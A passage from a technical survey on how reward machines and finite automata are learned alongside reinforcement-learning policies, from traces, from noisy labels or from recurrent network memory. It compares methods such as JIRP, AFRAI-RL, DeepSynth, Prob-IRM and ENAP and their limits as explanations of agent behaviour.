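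### Learning the automaton and the policy together

The methods share a loop. The agent starts with a one-state automaton, which gives it no memory, and learns a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning while recording its traces and their rewards. An automaton learner then builds an automaton that reproduces those rewards, and the agent adds the automaton's current state to its observation. The agent trains with this extended observation until it receives rewards that the automaton did not predict. The learner adds the trace to its data as a counterexample and builds a new automaton, and the agent resumes training with it.

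The parcel robot shows how the loop corrects mistakes. Suppose that every delivery earns a reward of 1 and that the learner always returns a smallest machine that fits its data. The first machine predicts a reward of 0 everywhere, and the robot's first accidental delivery contradicts it. The second machine still needs only one state, because it can fit the data by predicting a reward of 1 for every visit to the office. The robot therefore learns to step out of the office and back in, which earns 0 and provides the second counterexample. The learner now needs two states, but its data don't determine which state follows a delivery. If the new machine stays in the carrying state, the robot learns to fetch one parcel and then step in and out of the office. The second entry earns 0 and refutes that machine too.

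The last two machines each predicted a reward that did not exist, and the error came to light when a policy pursued that reward. Hyde and Santos (2024) saw the same thing in their experiments in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*. Their early machines were often wrong, but led to such poor policies that the agent soon found counterexamples.

The opposite error, in which the machine predicts 0 for a sequence that would earn a reward, can last much longer. The prediction doesn't steer the policy toward that sequence, so only exploration can reveal the mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) found that their agents had trouble learning a second reward once they had discovered one.

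### Getting the right traces

Gaon and Brafman tried an active learner, L\*, and a passive one, EDSM, each with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action leads to from each state. R-max builds a model of the environment and assumes that actions it has rarely tried earn the maximum reward, which makes it explore.

The simplest test was a slot machine with several arms, where the reward depended on the order of the pulls. One version rewarded pulling arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. An agent without memory settled on a single arm and earned nothing. Agents given the correct automaton at the start found the best policy within 100,000 steps. Among agents that had to learn the automaton, those using L\* did much better, because they could act out any query by pulling the arms in the right order. EDSM often produced automata that had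 too many states or missed the reward.

In a 5×5 grid where a robot cleaned stains and picked up fruit, queries were much harder to answer. Moves went in the wrong direction 40% of the time, so the robot often failed to reproduce the sequence that L\* queried. After a fixed number of failures, the program recorded the sequence as unrewarded, whether or not that was true. When fruit earned a reward only after the robot had removed every stain, R-max with EDSM came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with about 2 million for R-max with the correct automaton. L\* made little progress and built a large automaton that fitted the particular map. It did better than EDSM only when the reward depended on the robot's previous two moves, and it learned this short pattern in about 10 million steps.

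*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) introduced JIRP, a method that uses no queries. JIRP stores only the traces that contradict the current reward machine. It then uses a SAT solver to look for the smallest machine that fits those traces, or a faster variant of RPNI that may return a larger one. JIRP keeps a separate table of action values for each machine state and reuses a table when the new machine has a state equivalent to the old one.

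In a simulated office, JIRP found optimal policies within 150,000 steps. A hierarchical method and Q-learning with a flag for each type of event, showing whether it had happened yet, had reached only 60% of the best reward after 200,000. The gap was wider in a driving task, where the car had to stop for exactly one time step at each intersection on ordinary roads and never stop on priority roads. JIRP solved it within 100,000 steps, while the other two methods still received almost no reward after two million. A flag can show that the car has stopped at some point, but not whether it stopped at this intersection or for how long.

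Xu and colleagues returned to L\* in 2020, in the paper that also converts reward machines into accept-or-reject automata. To get the agent to act out each query, their method, AFRAI-RL, builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent brings about the next symbol in the queried sequence, and trains a separate policy on those rewards. After 500 failed episodes, it records a negative answer, which it corrects if the sequence turns up later.

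The benefit varied between tasks. When the agent had to visit four marked places in order, AFRAI-RL needed about 200,000 steps, while JIRP and two other methods did not succeed within a million. With six visits, AFRAI-RL needed about 4.0 million steps and JIRP about 4.5 million. According to the paper's introduction, AFRAI-RL is at least 88.8% faster than its rivals, but on the six-visit task it took about 89% as many steps as JIRP, a saving of only about 11%. Pan and colleagues' 2026 version of L\* is a more recent alternative that looks for answers to its queries in recorded demonstrations, so the agent doesn't have to act them out.

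Both JIRP and AFRAI-RL are proven to eventually find an optimal policy with probability one, provided that episodes last at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true reward machine. For the parcel robot's five cells and two machine states, that is 191 steps. For the office, a grid of 108 cells, it is more than 10³³, and the experiments used episodes of at most 1,000 steps. JIRP's experiments also used the RPNI variant, which the proof doesn't cover. The evidence that these methods work on tasks of this size is therefore experimental.

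### Rare rewards and hidden progress

The loop can't start if the agent never earns a reward by chance. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by learning an automaton from events that happen before any reward. The agent receives a small bonus for reaching new events, which leads it further into the task and produces longer traces. In the later version, the agent receives the bonus for entering an automaton state for the first time in an episode. Each automaton state has its own neural network, which controls the agent while the automaton is in that state.

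Without rewards as labels, a one-state automaton would fit every trace. DeepSynth avoids this by forbidding any pair of consecutive symbols that never occurs in the data. It then uses a SAT solver to find the smallest automaton that satisfies the restriction.

*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) treats progress through the task as a hidden variable, because the agent observes its position and its reward but not how many stages it has completed. The Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard statistical method for models with hidden states, estimates how the agent moves between combinations of position and progress. A second algorithm then joins combinations that must share an automaton state. The user must set an upper limit on the number of automaton states.

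This worked for automata of three to five states in grids of up to 5×5 cells. One of the tasks was to collect coffee, serve it to a guest on a couch and then go upstairs. An older SAT-based learner timed out after 150,000 seconds on the five-state task, even in a 3×3 grid.

The table summarises these experiments, which all date from 2019 to 2024.

| Method | Tasks | Symbols | Learned automaton | Training needed | Compared with |
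|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L\* or EDSM with Q-learning or R-max | slot machine, cleaning robot | raw states and actions | often too large; over 20 states counted as a failure | about 8 to 10 million steps for the robot's better results | the same algorithms with no automaton or the correct one |
| JIRP | driving, office, crafting | events chosen by the designer | in driving, equivalent to the true machine on all possible sequences | 100,000 to 400,000 steps | Q-learning with event flags, hierarchical learning |
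| AFRAI-RL | office, crafting | events chosen by the designer | provably correct on possible sequences, given long enough episodes | 170,000 to 4 million steps | JIRP, another reward-machine learner, a standard deep method |
| DeepSynth | crafting, an Atari game, other grids | objects or places reached | 2 to 7 states | 10 to 450 episodes; 300,000 for the Atari game | deep Q-networks, hierarchical methods |
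| Hidden Markov model | household grids | labelled objects | 3 to 5 states | random exploration, with cost measured in running time | a SAT-based learner |

### An automaton for Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player gets 100 points for a key and another 300 for opening a door, but nothing for the long climb beforehand. *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2024) includes the automaton that DeepSynth learned for the first room. The automaton's symbols come from a program that detects objects on the screen and reports which one the character is touching.

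The automaton has seven states. The agent starts in q₁, and touching the middle ladder leads to q₂. Touching the rope leads to q₃, either from q₂ or directly from q₁. Touching the right ladder leads to q₄, and touching the left ladder leads to q₅. Taking the key leads to q₆ and earns 100 points, and opening a door leads to q₇ and earns 300. The state doesn't change while the character touches nothing.

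A reward curve for this game can show when the agent first gets the key or opens a door. It is flat before that, so an agent stuck at the start looks the same as one that has nearly reached the key. The automaton shows the order of the landmarks and how far the agent has explored. For example, random play often reaches the right-hand ladder, so q₄ appears early in training. The direct transition from q₁ to q₃ shows a shortcut in which the character jumps to the rope without using the middle ladder. Hasanbeig and colleagues say even a human player might miss this shortcut.

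But the seven states don't show that the reward depends on history. Hasanbeig and colleagues say they can't be certain that it does, because they had no access to the game's internal state. DeepSynth creates states to reproduce the order in which the agent touched objects, whether or not two histories lead to different rewards. Several states do little more than record the last landmark. The diagram also contains both routes to the rope without indicating which one the trained agent prefers.

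The training results suggest that the automaton helped mainly by guiding exploration. One hierarchical method took two million steps to open a door, and two others took 100 million and 200 million. Neither a standard deep Q-network nor an earlier method that learns reward machines scored anything. DeepSynth also scored nothing when Hasanbeig and colleagues switched off its bonus, so having the automaton state as memory wasn't enough.

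### Steps that the task doesn't require

Hasanbeig and colleagues also tested DeepSynth on seven crafting tasks, in which an agent gathers materials and takes them to a workbench. They knew the correct automaton for each task, and the learned automaton had extra states in five of the seven. The first task requires only getting wood and then going to a crafting table. Three states are enough for this, but DeepSynth's automaton had six. The extra states record other materials, such as grass and iron, that the agent came across before earning the reward, because it starts with no information about which materials are irrelevant.

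They argue that this does no harm in training, because the agent learns to avoid the longer routes. It does matter for an explanation, because someone reading the six-state diagram could conclude that grass and iron play a part in the task. State merging did worse on the same problem. Its best-fitting automata had 49 states for the fifth task and 14 for the sixth, compared with six and five for DeepSynth.

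More data would remove some extra steps but not all of them. Suppose the parcel robot can enter the office only by crossing a doormat, and the labelling function outputs a symbol when it does. "Fetch a parcel and reach the office" then gives the same rewards in every possible episode as "fetch a parcel, cross the mat and reach the office". In a building where the office has a second entrance, the two descriptions would predict different rewards.

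Abate and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even someone who knows the environment completely may be unable to verify that a learned automaton is the one that generated the rewards. Their program tries to reduce the problem by removing one symbol at a time and checking whether the smaller automaton still classifies every recorded trace correctly. In the parcel example, it would remove the mat. Preferring the simpler automaton is sensible, but the data support the versions with and without the mat equally.

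The published machine from JIRP's driving experiment shows the same limit. In a typical run, the final machine differed from the true one, although the two gave the same rewards for every sequence of events that could happen on that map. The RPNI variant sends any transition missing from its data to a spare state with an arbitrary reward, so some arrows in such a diagram may be defaults rather than traffic rules. Printing the number of recorded traces next to each arrow would show which ones have no data behind them.

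High reward doesn't guarantee that the automaton is correct either. In one of Gaon and Brafman's cleaning tasks, Q-learning earned slightly more reward with the automata that EDSM had learned than with the correct one. The learned automata had partly encoded where objects were on that map, which helped the agent there but mixed facts about the map with the rule for earning rewards.

### Parts of the task that are missing

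A learned automaton can also be too small. Hyde and Santos's method doesn't need a list of events from the designer. It finds steps that appear identical but earn different rewards, then assigns machine states to the recorded steps to remove these conflicts. An integer program, which optimises over whole-number choices, first minimises the number of states and then the number of triggers for changing state.

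They tested it on four office tasks, with ten runs of each. The learned machines had the correct number of states for delivering coffee, delivering mail and patrolling four rooms. The fourth task was to deliver both coffee and mail, in either order. The correct machine for it has four states: carrying nothing, only coffee, only mail, or both. The learned machines averaged about 3.2 states.

Hyde and Santos explain that the agent occasionally learned only one of the two orders, which takes only three states. An average of 3.2 states suggests that this happened in most runs. The agent still performed optimally, so its reward curve doesn't show that the machine leaves out the other order.

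The timing of rewards also affects how much a learner can discover, because early rewards separate different histories long before a final reward does. In another experiment, an agent cooked breakfast, ate it and left. Cooking for a second turn carried a larger penalty than the first but doubled the reward for eating, from 1 to 2. When the agent received each reward immediately, the method needed about six stored traces and 4.4 seconds of solving time to find the correct number of states. When the agent received only the total at the end, the method needed about 22 traces and 1,103 seconds. In a longer version that included washing up, the method took 154 seconds with immediate rewards, but had found no stable solution after 100,000 seconds with a single final reward.

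The method can also make machines harder to read. To save time, Hyde and Santos assumed that a machine never returns to a state it has left. This makes no difference for their tasks, but a parcel robot that earns a reward for every delivery would need two new states for each delivery in the episode. Its two-state loop would become a chain whose length depends on how long the episode lasts.

### Noisy data and the size of the automaton

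Christoffersen, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* that the learners Gaon and Brafman had used are sensitive to noise and often produce large automata that depend on the particular sample, even when the reward follows a simple rule. A learner that must reproduce every recorded reward may add states just to account for a wrong one.

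Gaon and Brafman's own account supports the criticism. They had to shorten the traces and keep only the latest 1,000 unrewarded ones to prevent their automata from growing too large. If an automaton had more than 20 states, their program discarded it, halved the maximum length of the unrewarded traces and tried again.

Christoffersen and colleagues replaced exact fitting with an optimisation that also penalises size. Their method, AutRL, limits the number of states and adds a penalty for each transition between different states, so it can leave an odd trace unexplained when explaining it would require too many of these transitions. It also keeps an automaton that makes some wrong predictions as long as the agent is earning enough reward.

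AutRL was tested on three small tasks and a noisy version of one of them. In the noisy version, 10% of successful episodes earned no reward and 10% of actions had a random outcome. AutRL learned good policies from fewer steps than Recurrent-PPO, which uses a recurrent neural network as memory, and in some cases needed less than a tenth as many.

These results show that a small automaton can support good behaviour despite noise. They don't show how much smaller or more stable AutRL's automata are than earlier ones, because the experiments didn't directly compare AutRL with Gaon and Brafman's learners. An automaton's size also partly reflects the size limit and penalties the user chooses. For example, the penalty for each transition was 0.01 on one task and 0.6 on another.

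Hyde and Santos also objected that AutRL stored its action values in a table. In a small grid, a table learns faster than a neural network, with or without an automaton. For a fairer comparison, they gave the machine state to a deep Q-network and tested it against recurrent networks. The deep Q-network learned at least as fast on all four office tasks, but this doesn't count the time needed to learn the machine, which was about 12,000 seconds of solving for the four-room patrol.

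Penalising size also doesn't always produce the same automaton. In one of AutRL's tasks, the agent starts in the left half of a ten-cell hallway and has to reach the right end and then the left end. Christoffersen and colleagues show two runs that produced different automata. Both automata hold enough information for an optimal policy, but one misclassifies some histories. An automaton can therefore be small and useful to the agent while misrepresenting the task.

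### From the task to the agent

All these automata are learned from rewards, so they describe the agent's behaviour only if its actions depend on the automaton state. The traces alone can't establish that they do. Abate and colleagues collected all their data from an agent that chose its actions at random. Those traces were enough to recover automata with up to five states, although the agent's behaviour didn't depend on history.

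An agent can succeed without using the memory that its task seems to require. In Hyde and Santos's coffee task, the reward depends on whether the agent has coffee, but a deep Q-network with no memory did as well as the networks that had one. The shortest route to the office happened to pass the coffee machine, so the agent only had to follow that route. Gaon and Brafman found that plain R-max sometimes did better than the agents with learned automata in the cleaning task, because it could learn one good route that never required different actions in the same state. They expected this to become less common in larger environments.

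Training an agent on the automaton state gives it access to that memory, but the agent may still ignore it. When the policy is a table, one can easily check this by holding the observation fixed, changing the automaton state and seeing whether the preferred action changes. For a well-trained parcel robot in the middle of the corridor, the preferred action changes from left to right when "empty" becomes "carrying". In DeepSynth, the same test would mean giving one screen to the networks for two different automaton states. If they choose the same action on every screen that matters, the distinction between those states doesn't explain anything the agent does.

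The hallway task gives indirect evidence that an agent uses its automaton. In every cell, the best action is to go right until the agent has reached the right end, and left afterwards. No policy based only on the current cell can do both reliably. AutRL's agent has no memory apart from the automaton state, so if it performs optimally, it must be using that state.

So the best automaton for explaining the agent may also describe the task poorly. If an agent was trained on the hallway automaton that misclassifies some histories, those errors are part of its memory, and explaining the agent with the correct automaton would hide them. Likewise, a three-state machine for delivering coffee and mail leaves out half of the task, but it accurately shows which histories an agent trained on it can tell apart.

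## Where do the automaton's symbols come from?

An automaton can distinguish two histories only if they produce different traces, so the labelling function limits what any learning algorithm can find. In most experiments, a person writes this function. Programs can also build it by grouping similar observations or inferring it from an agent's behaviour. This saves work and can reveal events nobody thought to list, but someone then has to work out what the symbols mean.

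### Too few symbols, or too many

Suppose the parcel robot's labelling function has no symbol for picking up a parcel and outputs n for that step instead. A normal delivery, four steps left and four steps right, produces the trace n n n n n n n o and earns 1. The robot can also go three cells left, one right, one left and back to the office without reaching the shelf. That also takes eight steps and produces the same trace, but it earns 0. No automaton that reads only n and o can predict both rewards, however many states it has. An exact learner such as RPNI would find two different rewards on the same edge of its prefix tree, and Alergia would treat the reward as partly random.

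*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) points out that a reward machine can fail because a symbol is missing, even when the reward is Markovian. If entering a particular cell earns a reward and that cell has no label of its own, no reward machine can output the right rewards.

The opposite choice is to give every cell its own symbol. This keeps a full record of where the robot has been, and in a corridor of five cells the machine is still easy to read. In the office grid of 108 cells, however, the two-state machine for fetching coffee has 216 transitions, and a reader needs a map to see which cells contain a coffee machine. Camera images are worse because almost no image occurs twice, so every trace becomes a separate branch of the prefix tree and the algorithm has no shared continuations to compare.

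AutRL, the method of Christoffersen and colleagues, uses each combination of cell and action as a raw symbol, which makes 20 symbols in the hallway and 100 in a 5×5 grid. It penalises changes in the automaton's state, so most symbols leave the state unchanged and the automata stay small. Christoffersen and colleagues left large and continuous observation spaces as an open problem.

The alphabet also affects how many states the automaton needs. If the parcel robot had a load sensor, the labelling function could output a symbol for "reached the office with a parcel", and a one-state machine would predict every reward. The robot would still have to visit the shelf first, but the symbol would record that visit instead of the automaton state. State counts are therefore comparable only between automata with the same alphabet.

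### Symbols that people write

The eight symbols of the office grid stand for coffee, mail, the office, decorations and four marked places. An automaton that uses them is easy to read, which is the main advantage of handwritten labels. The disadvantage is that the designer has to decide which events matter before the algorithm has learned anything. This is reasonable for a known task, but a trained policy may respond to an event the designer left out, and no automaton over the chosen symbols can show that response.

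Handwritten labels also take work for each new task, because standard environments output only an observation and a reward. Several methods reduce this work. DeepSynth took its symbols from objects in segments of the screen. Other methods compress each observation into one of a limited number of codes. A language model can also write the labels.

Krug and Neider replace labels with formulas on the transitions. The user supplies a template, such as a lower and an upper limit for each component of the observation. A solver for logic and arithmetic then finds the limits, transitions and rewards of the smallest machine that reproduces every stored counterexample.

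The test used an office where the robot had to visit one inner room, then another, and then return to its starting point. When positions were whole numbers, the learned machine gave the same rewards as the true one on every possible trajectory. When positions were continuous, the edges of one learned box were off by up to about 0.002, so the machine predicted wrong rewards in thin strips along the room's boundary.

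Such formulas are readable when the observation has a few meaningful components, such as two coordinates, but not when they set bounds on thousands of pixel values. For raw observations, *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) trains a neural network as the labelling function. The network outputs a probability for each symbol in a fixed set, and it learns from limited or indirect supervision, without a correct label for every observation.

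### Inferring symbols from a policy

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the labelling function and the machine together, without seeing any rewards, labels or machine states. They do need other information:

- a finite environment whose transition probabilities they know
- an upper limit on the number of machine states
- the history policy, which gives the probability of each action in each environment state after each sequence of earlier states

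They also assume that the policy is optimal for an objective that favours some randomness as well as reward.

In the middle cell, the parcel robot goes left if it has come straight from the office and right if it has just been to the shelf. These two trajectories must therefore lead to different machine states, and Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. A SAT solver searches for a label for each cell and a transition for each label, so that the two trajectories in every negative example end in different machine states. A separate procedure can then find reward values that fit the policy.

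Trajectories longer than |S| · u_max² steps add no new constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is the upper limit on the number of machine states. At each point in a trajectory, the environment, the true machine and a candidate machine are each in some state. There are at most |S| · u_max² combinations of these states, so a longer trajectory must repeat one. Removing the steps between the repeats leaves all three in the same final states, so a shorter trajectory exposes the same mistake in the candidate.

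For the parcel robot, the limit is 5 × 2² = 20 steps. For a grid of 16 cells and four machine states, it is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, and listing every trajectory of that length is impossible in practice.

Shehab and colleagues therefore choose their queries. They first solve the problem with short trajectories, which leaves many candidate machines, and take a sample of them. They then look for pairs of slightly longer trajectories that about half the sampled machines place in the same state and half place in different states. For the most evenly split pairs, they check whether the policy acts differently after the two trajectories. If it does, they can discard every candidate that placed both in the same state. If it acts the same way, they learn nothing, because two different machine states can lead to the same actions. They add the pairs on which the policy acted differently as negative examples,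 solve the problem again and move on to trajectories one step longer.

The method was tested in a 4×4 grid where the robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell. In the first task, the robot repeatedly carried goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. In the second, it patrolled four rooms in order. With trajectories of up to nine steps, the solver found 12 solutions for the first task and 36 for the second. Within each task, the solutions differed only in the names of the labels and machine states, and all grouped the cells correctly.

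The table compares the two versions of the method on the patrol task.

| | All trajectories | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| Longest trajectory | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Trajectories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The chosen queries didn't always eliminate every incorrect candidate. The patrol task began with 1,152 candidates, of which 36 were correct. With a sample of 200 candidates, about 97% of 30 trials reached the correct 36 within 13 steps, compared with 83% for a sample of 100. Random queries still left 378 candidates on average. On the warehouse task, a sample of 100 was enough in all 15 trials.

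This approach is better suited to explaining an agent than learning from rewards is, because every constraint comes from a difference in the agent's behaviour. But it can't detect an event that affects the reward without changing what the agent does. The experiments were also small and used the exact policy. If the policy were estimated from recordings, a chance difference between two estimated probabilities could be mistaken for a negative example and add a state the automaton shouldn't have. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation, not yet a complete practical method.

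### Clusters of robot observations

Emergent Neural Automaton Policies (ENAP), a method by Pan and colleagues, starts from camera images and the robot's own position readings. A neural network turns each observation into a vector. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then finds regions where many vectors lie close together, and each cluster becomes a symbol. HDBSCAN also determines the number of clusters, so the researchers don't have to set the number of symbols in advance.

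A recurrent network summarises each history, and its training moves these summaries closer together while the symbol stays the same and further apart when the symbol changes. Without this part of the training, the automaton broke into fragments with many spurious transitions.

The modified L* keeps one representative summary for each automaton state. Its parts correspond to those of the original algorithm:

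| Part of L* | Version in ENAP |
|---|---|
| Membership query | The program looks up recorded histories similar to a representative, and reads off the actions and histories that followed. |
| Closedness | Every following history must be similar enough to some representative; otherwise it becomes a new state. |
| Counterexample | The beginning of a test trajectory that no path through the automaton can reproduce with similar actions. |

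A final step merges states that only prolong the same phase of the task, producing a Mealy machine in which each transition has a probability and an average action. A second network, which also receives the current observation, corrects this action before the robot carries it out. Training alternates between building the automaton and improving the networks, so the clusters change as it proceeds.

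Pan and colleagues used about 400 demonstrations for each simulated task and about 25 for each real-robot task. The table gives success rates, with the best competing method in each row.

| Task | ENAP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes (simulated) | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| Insert a peg (simulated) | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| Five steps in a fixed order (simulated) | 96.8% | 90.6% |
| Five steps with dependent subgoals (simulated) | 28.2% | 21.9% |
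| Stack a Lego brick (real) | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Sort cans into bowls (real) | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Move a clothes hanger (real) | 94.1% | 64.7% |

For the two five-step tasks, ENAP extracted its automaton from the internal representations of an existing robot model called FLOWER. The combined policy had 571 million parameters, compared with FLOWER's 947 million. The percentages for the real robot are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests 17 attempts per task. If so, the gap in the can-sorting task amounts to three attempts.

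These results show that the automaton and the correcting network work well together, but not how much of the behaviour the automaton explains, because the correcting network can change any action. In the Lego task, for example, the automaton had a decision point at the grasping stage when the brick had two possible starting positions. When there were six, it had only three branches, each covering positions that called for similar movements or looked similar to the camera. The correcting network handled the remaining differences, so a reader of the diagram would not learn that the robot treats all six positions differently.

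The automaton's structure also depends on choices unrelated to the task. Different image networks gave different automata for the same peg task, and the similarity threshold controls how finely the algorithm divides histories into states. Before analysing the diagrams, Pan and colleagues clustered the observations again with a simpler method to remove noise, so the symbols in a published diagram may not exactly match those in the controller.

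### When labels are wrong

Even a small error rate can make a long trace likely to contain a wrong label. If each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, all T labels in a trace are correct with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ.

| Error rate per label | 10 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
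| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0 |

Not every error matters, but one error can affect many later steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, note that a machine that treats every label as correct carries a mistake into all its later states. If the parcel machine reads a false p, it stays in "carrying" until the next visit to the office. If only the first delivery earns a reward, that visit moves the machine to its final state, where it wrongly remains for the rest of the episode.

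Rare events are especially prone to false alarms. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, in an office where two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. In 10,000 visits to random cells, about 185 are to coffee cells, and the sensor detects 183 of them. It also gives about 98 false alarms. So when the sensor fires, there is only about a 65% chance that there is coffee.

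One response is to keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one, but this works badly if the calculation treats repeated errors as independent. Li and colleagues describe a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. If it misjudges a cell once, it will probably do so again, so digging there repeatedly gives no new evidence. In the coffee example, two more steps on the same cell raise the calculated probability of having coffee from 65% to 96%, although nothing has changed. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by predicting the machine state directly from the whole history. According to Parac and colleagues, training that predictor requires correct labels.

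Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, learns the machine from noisy labels. It samples ten possible versions of each recorded trace, drawing each symbol according to its probability. Versions that come up more often get more weight. The learner then searches for a simple machine that reproduces versions carrying most of the total weight, so it can ignore those that probably contain errors. The method still assumes certainty about when an episode ends and whether it succeeded.

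In most of the Prob-IRM tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, and its detections were right 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM did about as well as a handwritten machine on two of the three office tasks. On the third, visiting four places in order, it succeeded when detections were right 90% of the time but did worse when they were right 80% of the time. An older method that treats every label as correct solved all three tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones.

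When each detection was right 80% of the time, Prob-IRM could learn to visit three places in order, but it began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five. At that accuracy, five independent detections are all right only about a third of the time.

A simpler approach treats a symbol as present whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. With sensors that were 80% accurate, a threshold of 0.7 accepted every detection and worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection and made learning impossible. In 2024, Verginis and colleagues combined thresholds with a gradually improving estimate of the labelling function. Their method restarts learning when that estimate changes a lot.

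A learner that tolerates errors in its traces can produce an incomplete explanation, because it may treat a rare but correct trace as an error. Parac and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent can succeed by visiting either A or B. The learner's penalty is 6 points for adding a transition for B and 5 for ignoring the traces that visit B, so it keeps a machine that contains only A.

Sensor noise can also change the learned machine in ways that don't reflect the task. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, Prob-IRM's learned machine worked better than the correct handwritten one because it was less likely to end an episode after a false detection. A reader could mistake this adaptation to noise for a rule of the task.

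### Finding out what a symbol means

Symbols made by a program don't come with names. In Shehab and colleagues' patrol task, the 36 solutions are the same machine with its symbols named differently, and the data give no reason to prefer one. Colouring the grid by label can show that a label covers a particular room, but not why the room matters, which could be its temperature or something inside it. Krug and Neider's formulas likewise give the boundaries of a region, but the reader still has to look up what is there.

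Pan and colleagues had a GPT model name image clusters from representative examples, using names such as "Hold". But a typical example may not show what separates a cluster from its neighbours, especially as the vectors also contain the arm's position. Some observations don't clearly belong to any cluster, and in the Lego task with six starting positions the program assigned them to the nearest one.

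A person can check a cluster's name by looking at borderline members of the cluster as well as typical ones. A stricter test is to give someone new observations and the list of names, and see whether they sort the observations as the program does. If they don't, either a name is wrong or a cluster has no simple meaning. The names need checking again after retraining, because the clusters may have changed.

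A wrong name for a symbol can mislead even if the automaton is accurate. Suppose a cluster contains every image in which the gripper is close to the brick, and someone names it "brick grasped". The automaton would still predict correctly that the arm rises next. But a reader would conclude that the robot checks its grip before lifting, even though it would also lift after missing the brick.

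## How is the memory of a recurrent policy turned into a state machine?

An agent that runs on a recurrent neural network already has a memory, so an algorithm can look for automaton states there instead of inferring them from traces. Because this memory is a vector of real numbers that rarely takes exactly the same value twice, extraction methods sort the vectors into finitely many groups, treat each group as a state, and record how the network moves between groups. Researchers first did this around 1990 with networks that recognise simple languages. In 2018, Koul and colleagues extended it to policies that play Atari games.

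### How a vector carries history

At each step, a recurrent policy extracts a vector of features fₜ from the observation, updates its memory vector h and chooses an action:

hₜ = δ(fₜ, hₜ₋₁)

aₜ ~ π(hₜ)

Earlier observations can affect the action only through hₜ₋₁, so anything the policy uses from the past must be in that vector.

If such a network controls the parcel robot, its memory in the middle cell must differ before and after the pick-up. The memory may also differ between two trips with a parcel, for example because one came later in the episode, even if the robot would behave the same way from then on. Koul and colleagues hypothesised that the continuous vector often records only a few discrete facts, or even one, such as whether the robot has a parcel. They didn't expect this of every policy. For instance, a policy that keeps a running average of a sensor reading might need a great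 many groups.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) gives an exact definition of the automaton inside a recurrent network. Each state is a memory vector, and two input sequences lead to the same state if they produce identical vectors. The network can't distinguish such sequences, because any further input sends both to the same new vector. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that this automaton is finite on a computer, because numbers are stored with limited precision. But a memory of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values, or about 10³⁰⁸, so a readable automaton has to treat many different vectors as the same state.

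Trained recurrent policies may use only a small part of the space of possible memory states. *Unraveling The Hidden Dynamical Structure In Recurrent Neural Policies* reports that the memory consistently settled into stable cycles as agents interacted with their environments, across a range of tasks, network designs and training methods.

### Extraction from language-recognising networks

Early work used networks that read strings produced by a known automaton. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network to predict the next symbol and then clustered its memory vectors. The vectors held information useful for prediction about the whole path through the automaton. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) reported that such a network could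 learn to recognise the automaton's strings perfectly, and concluded that clusters of its vectors could represent the automaton's states.

In 1991, Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, and Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, each presented a way to extract a complete automaton. The second group divided the range of each memory unit into q equal intervals, which gives q^N regions for N units. Their program starts from the network's initial vector and feeds in every symbol in turn. Whenever the memory enters a new region, the program adds a state and tries every symbol from there as well. If the region has been visited before, the program adds only a transition. It stops when no new regions appear, and a standard algorithm then merges redundant states.

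Giles and colleagues tested this on a language from a randomly generated ten-state automaton. They didn't look at the automaton until they had made their guess. Three of their four networks learned all 1,000 training strings. For some values of q, the extracted automaton matched the original exactly, although the networks themselves misclassified a small share of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. Other values of q usually gave automata with more than 100 states.

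The result therefore depended on q, a setting independent of the network. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) proposed increasing q from 2 and stopping at the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. In their experiments this was also the smallest such automaton. They tested the rule on 25 networks for each of several training sets. The table shows the average error on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each.

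| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
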